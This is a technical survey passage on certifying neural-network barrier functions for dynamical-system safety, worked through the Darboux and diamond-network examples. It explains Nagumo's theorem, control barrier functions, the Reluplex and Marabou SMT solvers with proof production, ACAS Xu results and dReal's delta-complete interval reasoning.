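# Neural network verification methods and the certification of barrier functions: SMT solvers, reachable sets and input-output verifiers

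## Barrier functions and the conditions a verifier must prove

A barrier function is a function of a dynamical system's state, used to prove that the system never enters an unsafe region. Its value is nonnegative on the states claimed safe and negative on the unsafe ones, so the system stays safe if the value never falls below zero as the system moves. Engineers apply the idea to cruise control, walking robots, drones and satellites. To prove safety without simulating the motion, a verifier must show that an inequality between the function's slope and the direction in which the system moves holds at every state in some region.

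Since around 2020, many researchers have trained neural networks to serve as barrier functions. Training such a network takes minutes, but proving that it satisfies the barrier inequality can take hours or fail. Programs for verifying neural networks already existed, but they mostly prove that every input in one set leads to an output in another. The barrier inequality does not have that form, because it multiplies the network's gradient by the equations of motion. Much of the research on certifying neural barriers is about working around this mismatch.

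### Systems, safe sets and invariance

The state x of a continuous-time dynamical system is a list of n real numbers, such as positions and velocities, that changes according to a rule dx/dt = f(x). A trajectory is a curve x(t) that follows this rule from some starting state. The function f is usually assumed to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This guarantees exactly one trajectory from each state.

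Many systems also have an input u that a controller chooses, such as a steering angle. Most of the literature on neural barriers deals with control-affine systems,

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

in which the input enters linearly and must come from a set U of admissible values. Once somebody fixes a feedback controller u = k(x), the input disappears and what remains is an ordinary system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)k(x).

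A safety problem adds an initial set X_I, where the system may start, and an unsafe set X_U, which it must never enter. Safety proofs usually rely on forward invariance, because it is impossible to check infinitely many trajectories one at a time, and each may run forever. A set C is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. A forward invariant set that contains X_I and does not intersect X_U proves that the system is safe.

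C is normally smaller than the complement of X_U. A car one metre from a wall and driving towards it at 100 km/h has not yet hit it, but no invariant set that excludes the collision can contain that state. Finding b therefore takes more than writing down a formula for the unsafe region.

### Barrier certificates and Nagumo's theorem

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced the barrier certificate for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps. For a purely continuous system dx/dt = f(x), a barrier certificate is a function b that satisfies three conditions:

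1. b(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X_I
2. b(x) < 0 for every x in X_U
3. L_f b(x) ≥ 0 for every x with b(x) = 0

The Lie derivative L_f b(x) = ∇b(x) · f(x) is, by the chain rule, the rate at which b changes along the trajectory through x. Condition 3 therefore means that b cannot be decreasing when it reaches zero. (Much of the literature gives certificates the opposite sign, which reverses the inequalities.) The method is attractive because it does not require computing which states the system can reach, as the later *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* points out.

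*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces Condition 3 to work by Nagumo in the 1940s, which Bony and Brezis rediscovered around 1970 and the inventors of barrier certificates apparently rediscovered again. For a smooth boundary, Nagumo's theorem concerns the set C where b(x) ≥ 0. If b is continuously differentiable, trajectories are unique, and ∇b(x) ≠ 0 wherever b(x) = 0, then C is forward invariant if and only if L_f b(x) ≥ 0 at every x with b(x) = 0. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) quotes a more general version that replaces the gradient with the cone of directions that do not leave the set, so it also covers boundaries with corners.

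*Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) shows why the clause about the gradient matters, using the counterexample b(x) = x³ and dx/dt = −1. The set where b ≥ 0 is the half-line x ≥ 0, and the state leaves it. Yet condition 3 holds, because the gradient of b vanishes at the boundary point x = 0, which makes L_f b(x) = 3x² · (−1) zero there.

One remedy is to make condition 3 strict by requiring L_f b(x) > 0 on the boundary. A zero gradient gives a zero Lie derivative, so the strict inequality rules out zero gradients there without a separate check. *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis* (Edwards, 2024) uses this version. The strict inequality is stronger than ordinary forward invariance requires. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) pairs the non-strict inequality with ordinary forward invariance and the strict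 one with strict forward invariance, and includes the nonzero gradient in its definition of a barrier function.

### The form with a class-K function

Conditions on the boundary alone suit a proof, but a controller needs a rule to follow at every state. The simplest extension is to require L_f b(x) ≥ 0 everywhere. However, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) points out that b can then never decrease, so every set of the form b(x) ≥ c inside C also becomes invariant. A car under this rule could never reduce its margin to the car in front, however large the margin.

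The form now in general use lets b decrease, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

L_f b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)) for every x in D.

Here D is a region that contains C, and α is an extended class-K function, meaning that it is strictly increasing on the whole real line and α(0) = 0. Where b(x) = 0, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality reduces to condition 3. If α(r) = λr for a positive constant λ, the inequality implies b(x(t)) ≥ b(x(0)) e^(−λt) for a trajectory that starts in C, so b can decrease towards zero but cannot become negative.

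This form does not need the nonzero-gradient assumption if D is open and includes a layer of states just outside C. In that layer b is negative, so −α(b(x)) is positive and b must increase. Therefore b cannot fall from zero to below zero along any trajectory. Konda and colleagues use this argument in a proof that makes no assumption about the gradient. If the inequality holds only on C, the assumption is needed again. In the cubic example with α(r) = 3r^(2/3) for r ≥ 0, the inequality holds with equality at every x ≥ 0, but the state still leaves C.

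Ames and colleagues note that their main theorem of 2017 did not state the gradient condition, although its proof relied on it. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) adopt that theorem in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They require the inequality only where b(x) ≥ 0 and do not mention the gradient. A verifier that uses this version should also check either that the gradient is nonzero on the boundary or that the inequality holds in a thin layer outside it.

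### First running example: the Darboux benchmark

The Darboux system is a standard test problem with two state variables and no input:

dx1/dt = x2 + 2·x1·x2
dx2/dt = −x1 + 2·x1² − x2²

The state space is the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], and the initial set is [0, 1] × [1, 2]. The unsafe set contains the states where x1 + x2² ≤ 0, which is the region inside a parabola that opens to the left.

The edge of the unsafe set, the parabola x1 + x2² = 0, cannot serve as the boundary because the state can cross it into the unsafe set. This happens at the point (−0.25, −0.5), where x1 + x2² changes at the rate −0.375. A valid boundary must run between that stretch of the parabola and the initial set.

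A polynomial does the job:

b(x) = 12·x2² − 8·x1² + 10·x1 − 5.

On the initial set, b is at least 7. On the unsafe set, x2² ≤ −x1, which keeps b below −4.8. Multiplying out the Lie derivative gives L_f b(x) = −2·x2·b(x), which is zero wherever b is zero. A polynomial whose Lie derivative is a multiple of itself is called a Darboux polynomial. The gradient (10 − 16·x1, 24·x2) vanishes only at (0.625, 0), where b = −1.875, so it is nonzero wherever b is zero. Nagumo's theorem therefore applies, and b is a barrier certificate.

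Some verifiers would reject this barrier certificate even though it is correct, because they check conditions stricter than safety requires. The strict boundary condition fails because L_f b is exactly zero on the boundary. The class-K form holds inside C with α(r) = 4r, because x2 never exceeds 2. Outside C, where x2 is negative, b falls instead of rising, and no choice of α satisfies the condition there.

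In this benchmark, a trajectory that starts at the corner (1, 2) of the initial set, where x1 grows at the rate 6, leaves the square in less than a fifth of a time unit. The polynomial's certificate still applies after that because its identity holds on the whole plane, but the certificate of a network checked only on the square applies only until the trajectory exits.

### Control barrier functions

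When the input is still free, the question changes from "is b falling?" to "can some input stop b from falling too fast?". Researchers had extended barrier certificates to controlled systems before, under a stronger condition. Ames and co-authors introduced the present line of control barrier functions in 2014, at first with functions that blow up at the boundary, and later refined it to the form that most work now uses. A continuously differentiable b is a control barrier function (CBF) if some extended class-K function α satisfies

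sup over u in U of [ L_f b(x) + L_g b(x) u ] ≥ −α(b(x)) for every x in D,

where L_g b(x) = ∇b(x) g(x) records how strongly each component of the input pushes b up or down. With a nonzero gradient on the boundary, any Lipschitz controller whose inputs satisfy the bracketed inequality keeps the system in C. In practice a small optimisation program often runs at each instant and picks the admissible input closest to what some other controller wanted to do.

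With unlimited inputs the supremum is infinite unless L_g b(x) = 0. A violation on the boundary is therefore a state with

b(x) = 0, L_g b(x) = 0 and L_f b(x) < 0,

a state at which b is falling and no input has any effect on it. This is the criterion that Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, start from for smooth barriers. With lower and upper limits on each input, the best choice takes the upper limit where the entry of L_g b is positive and the lower limit where it is negative, so the condition remains checkable but now contains a switch for each input.

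A function b can fail as a barrier certificate for a closed loop with one controller and still be a valid CBF, because a better controller may exist. In the formulation of Vertovec and colleagues, verifying a CBF means proving that b(x) < 0 at every state outside the designated safe set, and that every state inside it either has b(x) < 0 or satisfies the CBF inequality.

### Neural networks and the three places they can stand

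A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Write z_0 = x for the input. Each hidden layer i = 1, …, L has a weight matrix W_i and a bias vector r_i (the letter b being taken), and computes

p_i = W_i z_(i−1) + r_i, z_i = σ(p_i),

where the activation function σ acts on each entry separately. The entries of p_i are the pre-activations of the neurons in that layer. The output layer has no activation: y = W_(L+1) z_L + r_(L+1).

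Two activations recur in work on barriers. The rectified linear unit is ReLU(p) = max(0, p). A ReLU network is affine on each piece of a partition of the state space, with kinks where a pre-activation is zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(p) = (e^p − e^(−p)) / (e^p + e^(−p)), is smooth and takes values between −1 and 1. For a network with a single output, the chain rule gives the gradient as a product of matrices,

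∇b(x) = W_(L+1) · diag(σ′(p_L)) · W_L ⋯ diag(σ′(p_1)) · W_1.

For ReLU, each σ′ is 0 or 1, except at a kink, where it is undefined. For tanh, σ′(p) is 1 − tanh²(p), which varies continuously with the state.

A network can enter the barrier problem in three places, and each puts a different load on the verifier.

When a neural network serves as the **barrier**, it has one output, and both its value and its gradient appear in the conditions. Networks are more flexible than the older technique, sum-of-squares optimisation, which generally needs the dynamics and the barrier to be polynomials. On an obstacle-avoidance problem, Zhang and colleagues compared a ReLU network of 32 neurons with sum-of-squares polynomials of degree 2 to 10. The network's safe region had a volume of 37.8, against 31.4 for the best polynomial, which had degree 6. The network took 263 seconds to train, against 20 for that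 polynomial. This comparison covers one system and one network, so it shows that a gain is possible but gives little evidence of how large it usually is.

A network used as the controller has one output per control input and serves as k(x) in the closed loop. Only its value enters the Lie derivative, multiplied by L_g b(x). Edwards trains such a controller together with a certificate.

When the network is the **model** of the dynamics, it has n outputs and replaces f. A proof about the model applies to the real equations only if the model's error is bounded. Edwards handles this by writing dx/dt = N(x) + d, where N is the network and d is any disturbance no larger than a proven bound δ. If δ bounds the Euclidean length of d, the boundary condition becomes ∇b(x) · N(x) − δ‖∇b(x)‖ ≥ 0, so the required margin grows with both the error bound and the steepness of the barrier.

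### Second running example: the diamond network

The smallest network that causes real trouble has four neurons. Since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), the function

b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2|

is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The rows of W_1 are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the hidden biases are zero, every output weight is −1, and the output bias is 1. The states with b(x) ≥ 0 form a diamond with its corners at distance 1 from the origin.

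Zhang and colleagues pair it with the system dx1/dt = x1 + u, dx2/dt = −x1 + 5·x2, an unlimited input, and a disc of radius 3 as the safe region. The diamond lies well inside the disc. Wherever the gradient exists, L_g b(x) is 1 or −1, never zero, so the criterion for unlimited inputs finds no violation.

The diamond is nonetheless not invariant. At the top corner (0, 1), x2 grows at rate 5 and the input has no influence on it, so the state leaves the diamond. The barrier inequality requires u to be about −5 or lower just to the right of the corner and about 5 or higher just to the left, and no input satisfies both. The gradient does not exist at the corner, so a check that relies on the gradient misses the one point where the proof fails.

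### Samples and proofs

Training uses a finite set of states. The loss function penalizes sampled states that violate the conditions, so a loss of zero means that no sampled state violates them, but it establishes nothing about the other states. The diamond is an extreme case because the violation occurs only at isolated points, which a random sample hits with probability zero. In a more ordinary case, Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network for a spacecraft problem with six state variables, and the network still exhibited a safety violation after training.

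Any finite grid of samples leaves space between its points, so adding samples alone does not prove the condition. A grid with spacing 0.01 has about 160,000 points on the Darboux square and about 4 × 10^15 on a six-dimensional box of the same width. Samples become a proof only when combined with a bound on how much the condition can change from one point to the next. Verifiers compute these bounds.

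A verifier is **sound** if it never declares a false property true. It is **complete** if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness takes more computing time, and many practical verifiers give it up by replacing the network or the dynamics with simpler upper and lower bounds. When these bounds are too loose, the verifier can neither prove nor refute the property. A safety certificate must have soundness, because it is useless if the property it certifies may be false. Failing to get a proof is less serious, since it only means more computation or retraining the network, and a learner can add any counterexample to its training data and try again.

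Three kinds of verifier can be used on neural networks. SMT solvers check whether any state satisfies the negation of the condition, written as a logical formula over real numbers. Output reachable-set methods compute or enclose the set of all outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Input-output verifiers prove that the output satisfies a given constraint for every input in a set, typically by bounding the output and splitting the input set where the bounds are too loose.

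## SMT solvers for ReLU networks: Reluplex and Marabou

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for one kind of arithmetic, here linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Given the negation of a property, the solver returns SAT and a violating input if it finds one. Running the network on that input confirms the violation. If no such input exists, the solver returns UNSAT, and the property holds.

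### Encoding a network as constraints

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, represent each ReLU neuron by two variables, its pre-activation p and its output z. Linear equations connect the outputs of one layer to the pre-activations of the next. The activation itself is not linear, but it amounts to a choice between two linear cases:

- active: p ≥ 0 and z = p
- inactive: p ≤ 0 and z = 0

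For the diamond network b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, number the four hidden neurons 1 to 4 and write y for the output. The encoding is

p1 = x1, p2 = −x1, p3 = x2, p4 = −x2
z_k = ReLU(p_k) for k = 1, …, 4
y = 1 − z1 − z2 − z3 − z4.

The property adds further linear constraints on x1, x2 and y.

The obvious way to decide such a query is to solve a linear problem for every combination of cases. That means 16 problems for the diamond and about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 neurons. Before 2017, dedicated tools worked only on very small networks, for example those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

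### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex keeps the equations in a tableau, with each "basic" variable alone on the left and the "non-basic" variables on the right. It also stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for each variable. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the algorithm changes its value and recomputes the basic variables. To change a basic variable, it must first pivot, swapping that variable with a non-basic one that has room to change. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable has room to change in the direction needed, the problem has no solution.

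Reluplex allows a second kind of temporary error, in which a neuron's z differs from ReLU(p). It repairs the pair by changing either value to match the other, then fixes any variable this pushes out of bounds. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that is in effect half of the diamond, with p1 = x, p2 = −x and y = z1 + z2. The query is to find an x in [0, 1] with y in [0.5, 1]. All values start at zero, and each equation has an auxiliary variable that measures its error and must end at zero.

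1. The output y is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5. This breaks the output equation, and a pivot restores it by raising z1 to 0.5.
2. Neuron 1 now has p1 = 0 and z1 = 0.5. The solver repairs it by raising p1 to 0.5.
3. The equation p1 = x no longer holds, so the solver raises x to 0.5.
4. The equation p2 = −x then requires p2 = −0.5. Since z2 is already zero, neuron 2 is consistent.

Every constraint now holds and the answer is SAT, with x = 0.5. The solver never had to choose a case for either neuron.

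Repairs do not always converge like this. When the solver has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the query into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and searches each separately. Katz and colleagues found the threshold of five by experiment.

Bound tightening reduces the number of splits. From a tableau row v = Σ c_j v_j, the solver derives an upper bound on v by using the upper bound of each v_j with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each v_j with a negative one. It derives a lower bound with the two swapped. If the lower bound of a pre-activation becomes positive, the neuron must be active in every remaining solution, and if the upper bound becomes negative, it must be inactive, so in both cases the neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix all the others.

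If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible. The solver then goes back to the split that caused the contradiction, which may not be the latest one. If that is split 5 of 8, the solver can discard splits 6, 7 and 8 at once.

This procedure is sound and complete in theory, but the implementation is not strictly sound, because it uses floating-point numbers for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the tableau when the error exceeds 10^(−6). Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but provides no guarantee.

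### Two queries on the diamond network

The first query is satisfiable if some state has b(x) ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ 1.5. From p1 = x1 the solver derives p1 ≥ 1.5, so neuron 1 is active and z1 ≥ 1.5. The other three outputs cannot be negative, so y ≤ 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The query requires y ≥ 0, so the answer is UNSAT. Neurons 3 and 4 could still be active or inactive, but the contradiction holds either way, so the solver makes no split.

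The second query checks whether b(x) ≤ 0.3 anywhere on the square [−0.3, 0.3] × [−0.3, 0.3]. The smallest value of b there is 0.4, at the corners, so the answer should again be UNSAT. The work needed to reach that answer depends on the bounds.

Suppose the solver uses no upper bounds on the ReLU outputs. The linear constraints then permit x1 = x2 = 0 with z1 = 0.7 and y = 0.3, where only neuron 1 is inconsistent. Resetting z1 to zero raises y to 1, and another ReLU output must increase to bring y back down. No sequence of repairs can succeed, so the solver splits on neuron 1. In the active case x1 ≥ 0, so p2 = −x1 is at most zero and neuron 2 is inactive. A split on the sign of x2 likewise fixes neurons 3 and 4. This leaves four sign cases instead of 16. In each of them y = 1 − |x1| − |x2| ≥ 0.4, which contradicts y ≤ 0.3.

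Simple upper bounds do not help. Each z_k is at most 0.3, which gives only y ≥ 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and even after one split y could be as low as 0.1. A better bound uses the shape of the ReLU function. If p ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line between its two endpoints:

z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ p, this line encloses the graph in a triangle. With l = −0.3 and u = 0.3, it gives z_k ≤ 0.5·p_k + 0.15 for each neuron. Adding the four inequalities cancels the pre-activations, because p1 + p2 = 0 and p3 + p4 = 0. This gives z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 ≤ 0.6, so y ≥ 0.4, and the solver refutes the query without splitting. The simple bounds failed because they allowed neurons 1 and 2 to reach 0.3 at the same state. The triangle bound is exact in this example because the network is symmetric. In general it is looser, and splits remain necessary.

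### Why the worst case stays hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, even if the property involves only linear constraints on inputs and outputs. A violating input is easy to check, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the network.

Katz and colleagues argue for this by turning a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three literals be true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. For literals q1, q2 and q3 with values 0 or 1, a single neuron computes

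1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The output layer adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can equal their number. A fast network verifier would therefore also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

The original proof has a gap, because network inputs are real numbers. Katz and colleagues try to keep each input x near 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small ε. This expression is zero at x = 0.5, so setting every input to 0.5 meets the requirement and satisfies every clause of every formula. Requiring the expression to equal ε would leave only 0 and 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs the construction and shows that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one layer. The claim that the problem belongs to NP also had a gap, since a real-valued input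 might need too many digits to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing bound on the number of digits. The theorem therefore holds, and it applies even to small neural barriers with one hidden layer.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB could replace. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total.

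The first test used eight simple queries on two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The general SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. But all eight were satisfiable, so the test measures how quickly a solver finds a satisfying input, not how quickly it proves that none exists.

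Proofs of absence took far longer, as a selection from the ten safety properties shows:

| Property | Networks and result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| For an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
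| For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 refuted | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

The refutation confirmed a fault that engineers had also seen in simulation. For every property, the depth of nested splits stayed far below 300, so the solver never had to split on most neurons. In 2017, it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. The results also showed that networks of identical size can differ greatly in difficulty, since the solver proved one property for 41 of the 45 networks but failed on the other four.

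### What Marabou changed

Marabou started as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine, and at first it handled only ReLU and maximum functions. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, which keeps the case-splitting search but replaces much of what happens between splits.

DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as Marabou's default procedure. Reluplex repairs one neuron at a time, whereas DeepSoI minimises the sum of the violations of all neurons. For a ReLU with input p and output z, the violation can be measured as the smaller of z and z − p. The linear constraints keep both values non-negative, so the smaller one is zero exactly when z = ReLU(p). The solver then splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the sum.

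Marabou 2.0 also computes bounds layer by layer at every new search state. Its default method, CROWN, uses the same upper line as the triangle bound, which is enough to refute the second diamond query before any split. Each ReLU now has an auxiliary variable, so a split only changes bounds and adds no equations to the tableau. The developers measured that this cuts the simplex engine's running time by more than half. Marabou 2.0 ran at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 test queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

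Marabou can divide a query among several processors. For networks with up to ten inputs, it does so by cutting the input region into boxes. Barrier problems may benefit from this, since most neural barriers have fewer than ten state variables.

### Proofs that another program can check

An UNSAT answer from a floating-point solver is a weak basis for a safety certificate, because a rounding error or a bug could have produced it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

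The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds one multiplier for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives an equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem on linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The tree also includes bounds that follow from a ReLU rather than an equation, as lemmas, each with the rule that justifies it.

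For the first diamond query, the tree would be a single node. A lemma gives z1 ≥ 1.5, because p1 ≥ 1.5 and a ReLU's output is never below its input. Taking the output equation with multiplier 1 and all others with multiplier 0 gives y + z1 + z2 + z3 + z4 = 1, but the left side is at least 1.5. The tree for the second query, solved by splitting, would have four leaves. In the leaf with x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, the equations combine to y + x1 + x2 = 1, but the bounds limit the left side to at most 0.9.

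Isac and colleagues ran their proof-producing version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries and found 113 of them unsatisfiable. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which the checker rejected 77. cvc5, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic, showed that all 77 leaves were unsatisfiable, each in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even where its proofs were wrong. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. That figure somewhat understates the overhead, because the team switched off the bound-tightening steps that could not yet produce proofs and left preprocessing out of the proofs.

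A checker can also contain mistakes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this by proving the Farkas lemma within Imandra, a theorem prover, and building the checker on that proof. Proof size is a harder problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore looks for smaller proofs of the same result.

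These proofs can also speed up the search. *PICID* (2025) extracts from each proof the few splits that caused a contradiction, and the solver then avoids that combination elsewhere. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses these combinations in later queries on the same network, provided the new input and output sets lie inside the old ones. A verifier can therefore reuse them when it divides the state space of a finished barrier into smaller pieces, but not when the barrier is retrained after a counterexample, because retraining changes the weights.

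Marabou is no longer among the leading verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools, and Marabou is not one of them, though NeuralSAT, which has the search architecture of an SMT solver, came second.

### What fits barrier certification and what does not

Two of the three conditions on a barrier certificate concern only the sign of b on a given set. If b is a ReLU network and the set is a polyhedron, meaning that linear inequalities describe it, each condition is a query of the kind above. For the Darboux benchmark, the initial set is the box [0, 1] × [1, 2], and the query asks whether b(x) ≤ 0 at any state in it. (The condition itself allows b(x) = 0, but Reluplex as published takes only non-strict inequalities, so the query demands slightly more than necessary.)

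The unsafe set of the same benchmark, x1 + x2² ≤ 0, and a disc-shaped obstacle, x1² + x2² ≤ r², cannot be expressed with linear constraints because of the squared terms. The usual workaround is to enclose the set in a polygon and prove that b is negative on the whole polygon. If the solver returns a state inside the polygon but outside the disc, that state does not show whether b is negative on the disc, and the user needs a polygon with more sides.

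This can work well when there is a wide enough margin, as there is for the diamond. Its safe region is a disc of radius 3, and the unsafe set is everything outside that disc. The first worked query and its three mirror images, with x1 ≤ −1.5, x2 ≥ 1.5 and x2 ≤ −1.5, prove that the diamond lies in a square of half-width 1.5. The corners of that square are about 2.12 from the origin, so the four linear queries prove that the diamond lies inside the disc, even though the solver cannot express the disc itself.

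The condition on the Lie derivative is harder to check because the gradient is not among the network's outputs, and the dynamics may contain products of variables, such as 2·x1·x2 in the Darboux system, or sines, as in almost any model with an angle. Marabou 2.0 accepts products of two variables and the sigmoid and tanh activations, but only its bounding and relaxation methods handle them. The complete search and the proof checker do not, so the solver may end without an answer. Wu and colleagues do not list sine among the supported functions.

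When the network is only the controller, splitting the check between two tools can avoid the problem. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove invariance for discrete-time systems this way. They divide the candidate invariant set into pieces. For each piece, a network verifier bounds the controller's output, and a general SMT solver then checks that every output within those bounds leads to a next state inside the set. If the check fails, they look for a real violation or divide the piece further. This took seconds for controllers with two layers of 1,024 neurons, whereas checking the network and dynamics in a single formula took over an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56. The method does not carry over directly to a neural barrier in continuous time, because this kind of verifier does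 not bound the gradient.

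## SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic: dReal, Z3 and iSAT in the synthesis loop

Some SMT solvers work with nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, so they accept the whole barrier condition at once, with the network's gradient multiplied by the dynamics. The query asks for a state that violates any of the three conditions on a barrier certificate:

(x in X_I and b(x) < 0) or (x in X_U and b(x) ≥ 0) or (b(x) = 0 and L_f b(x) ≤ 0).

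The last part uses the strict boundary condition, so after an "unsat" answer the gradient needs no separate check. Work on neural barriers has mostly relied on dReal, iSAT3 and Z3. dReal and iSAT3 narrow down boxes of states and accept sines, exponentials and tanh as well as polynomials. Z3 uses algebra and accepts only polynomials, but its answers are exact.

### Interval constraint propagation

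dReal and iSAT3 start with a box, meaning one interval for each variable, that contains every state of interest. They contract the box by using each constraint to narrow each variable's interval. If an interval becomes empty, the box contains no solution and the solver discards it. When contraction stalls, the solver cuts the box in two and treats each half in the same way. If no box is left, the formula has no solution. If a box survives until it is very small, the solver reports it as a possible solution.

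Take the diamond network b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2| and ask whether its boundary reaches the unsafe states outside the disc of radius 3:

b(x) = 0 and x1² + x2² ≥ 9, with x in [−4, 4] × [−4, 4].

The first constraint gives |x1| = 1 − |x2|. Since |x2| cannot be negative, |x1| is at most 1, and the interval for x1 shrinks from [−4, 4] to [−1, 1]. The same argument shrinks the interval for x2. On the new box x1² + x2² is at most 2, which contradicts the second constraint, so the solver returns "unsat" without splitting the box. The argument also works with b(x) ≥ 0 in place of b(x) = 0, which covers the whole diamond, whereas Reluplex needed a polygon and four queries for this.

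Lowering the threshold from 9 to 1.5 makes a split necessary. The largest value of x1² + x2² on the diamond's boundary is 1, so the answer should still be "unsat", but the contracted box allows values up to 2. The solver therefore cuts the box at x1 = 0. In the half with x1 ≥ 0:

1. x2² is at most 1, so x1² is at least 0.5 and x1 is at least 0.707.
2. From |x2| = 1 − |x1|, |x2| is at most 0.293 and x2² is at most 0.086.
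3. x1² must then be at least 1.414, but x1 is at most 1, so this half is empty.

The other half is its mirror image. The split helped because the constraint x1² ≥ 0.5 removes the middle of the interval [−1, 1], and a single interval cannot leave out its middle.

Functions such as tanh fit the same scheme, because a solver can compute their range over an interval and also work backwards. For example, if tanh(p) must be at least 0.5, then p must be at least about 0.549. Interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors can only make a box too large. This makes an "unsat" result more reliable than one from Reluplex.

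### Delta-completeness and false alarms

dReal's guarantee depends on a small positive number δ that the user chooses. Write every constraint in the formula as t(x) ≥ 0 or t(x) > 0. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each 0 with −δ. An equation t(x) = 0 stands for the pair t(x) ≥ 0 and −t(x) ≥ 0, so its weakening is |t(x)| ≤ δ. For a formula whose variables range over bounded intervals, a **δ-complete** solver always returns one of two answers:

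- unsat: the original formula has no solution
- delta-sat: the weakened formula has a solution

An "unsat" answer therefore proves that the original formula has no solution, but "delta-sat" may be a false alarm, because the weakened formula can have a solution when the original has none. In that case the definition permits either answer.

In the diamond example, no state satisfies both b(x) = 0 and x1² + x2² > 1, but the corner (1, 0) satisfies the first constraint and has x1² + x2² = 1. It satisfies the relaxed constraint x1² + x2² > 1 − δ for every positive δ, so dReal may return "delta-sat" however small δ is.

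Barrier conditions have this problem whenever the Lie derivative is zero on the boundary. The Darboux polynomial b(x) = 12·x2² − 8·x1² + 10·x1 − 5 is an example, since L_f b(x) = −2·x2·b(x). The query that matches Nagumo's theorem, b(x) = 0 and L_f b(x) < 0, has no solution. Every state on the boundary satisfies the weakened query, |b(x)| ≤ δ and L_f b(x) < δ.

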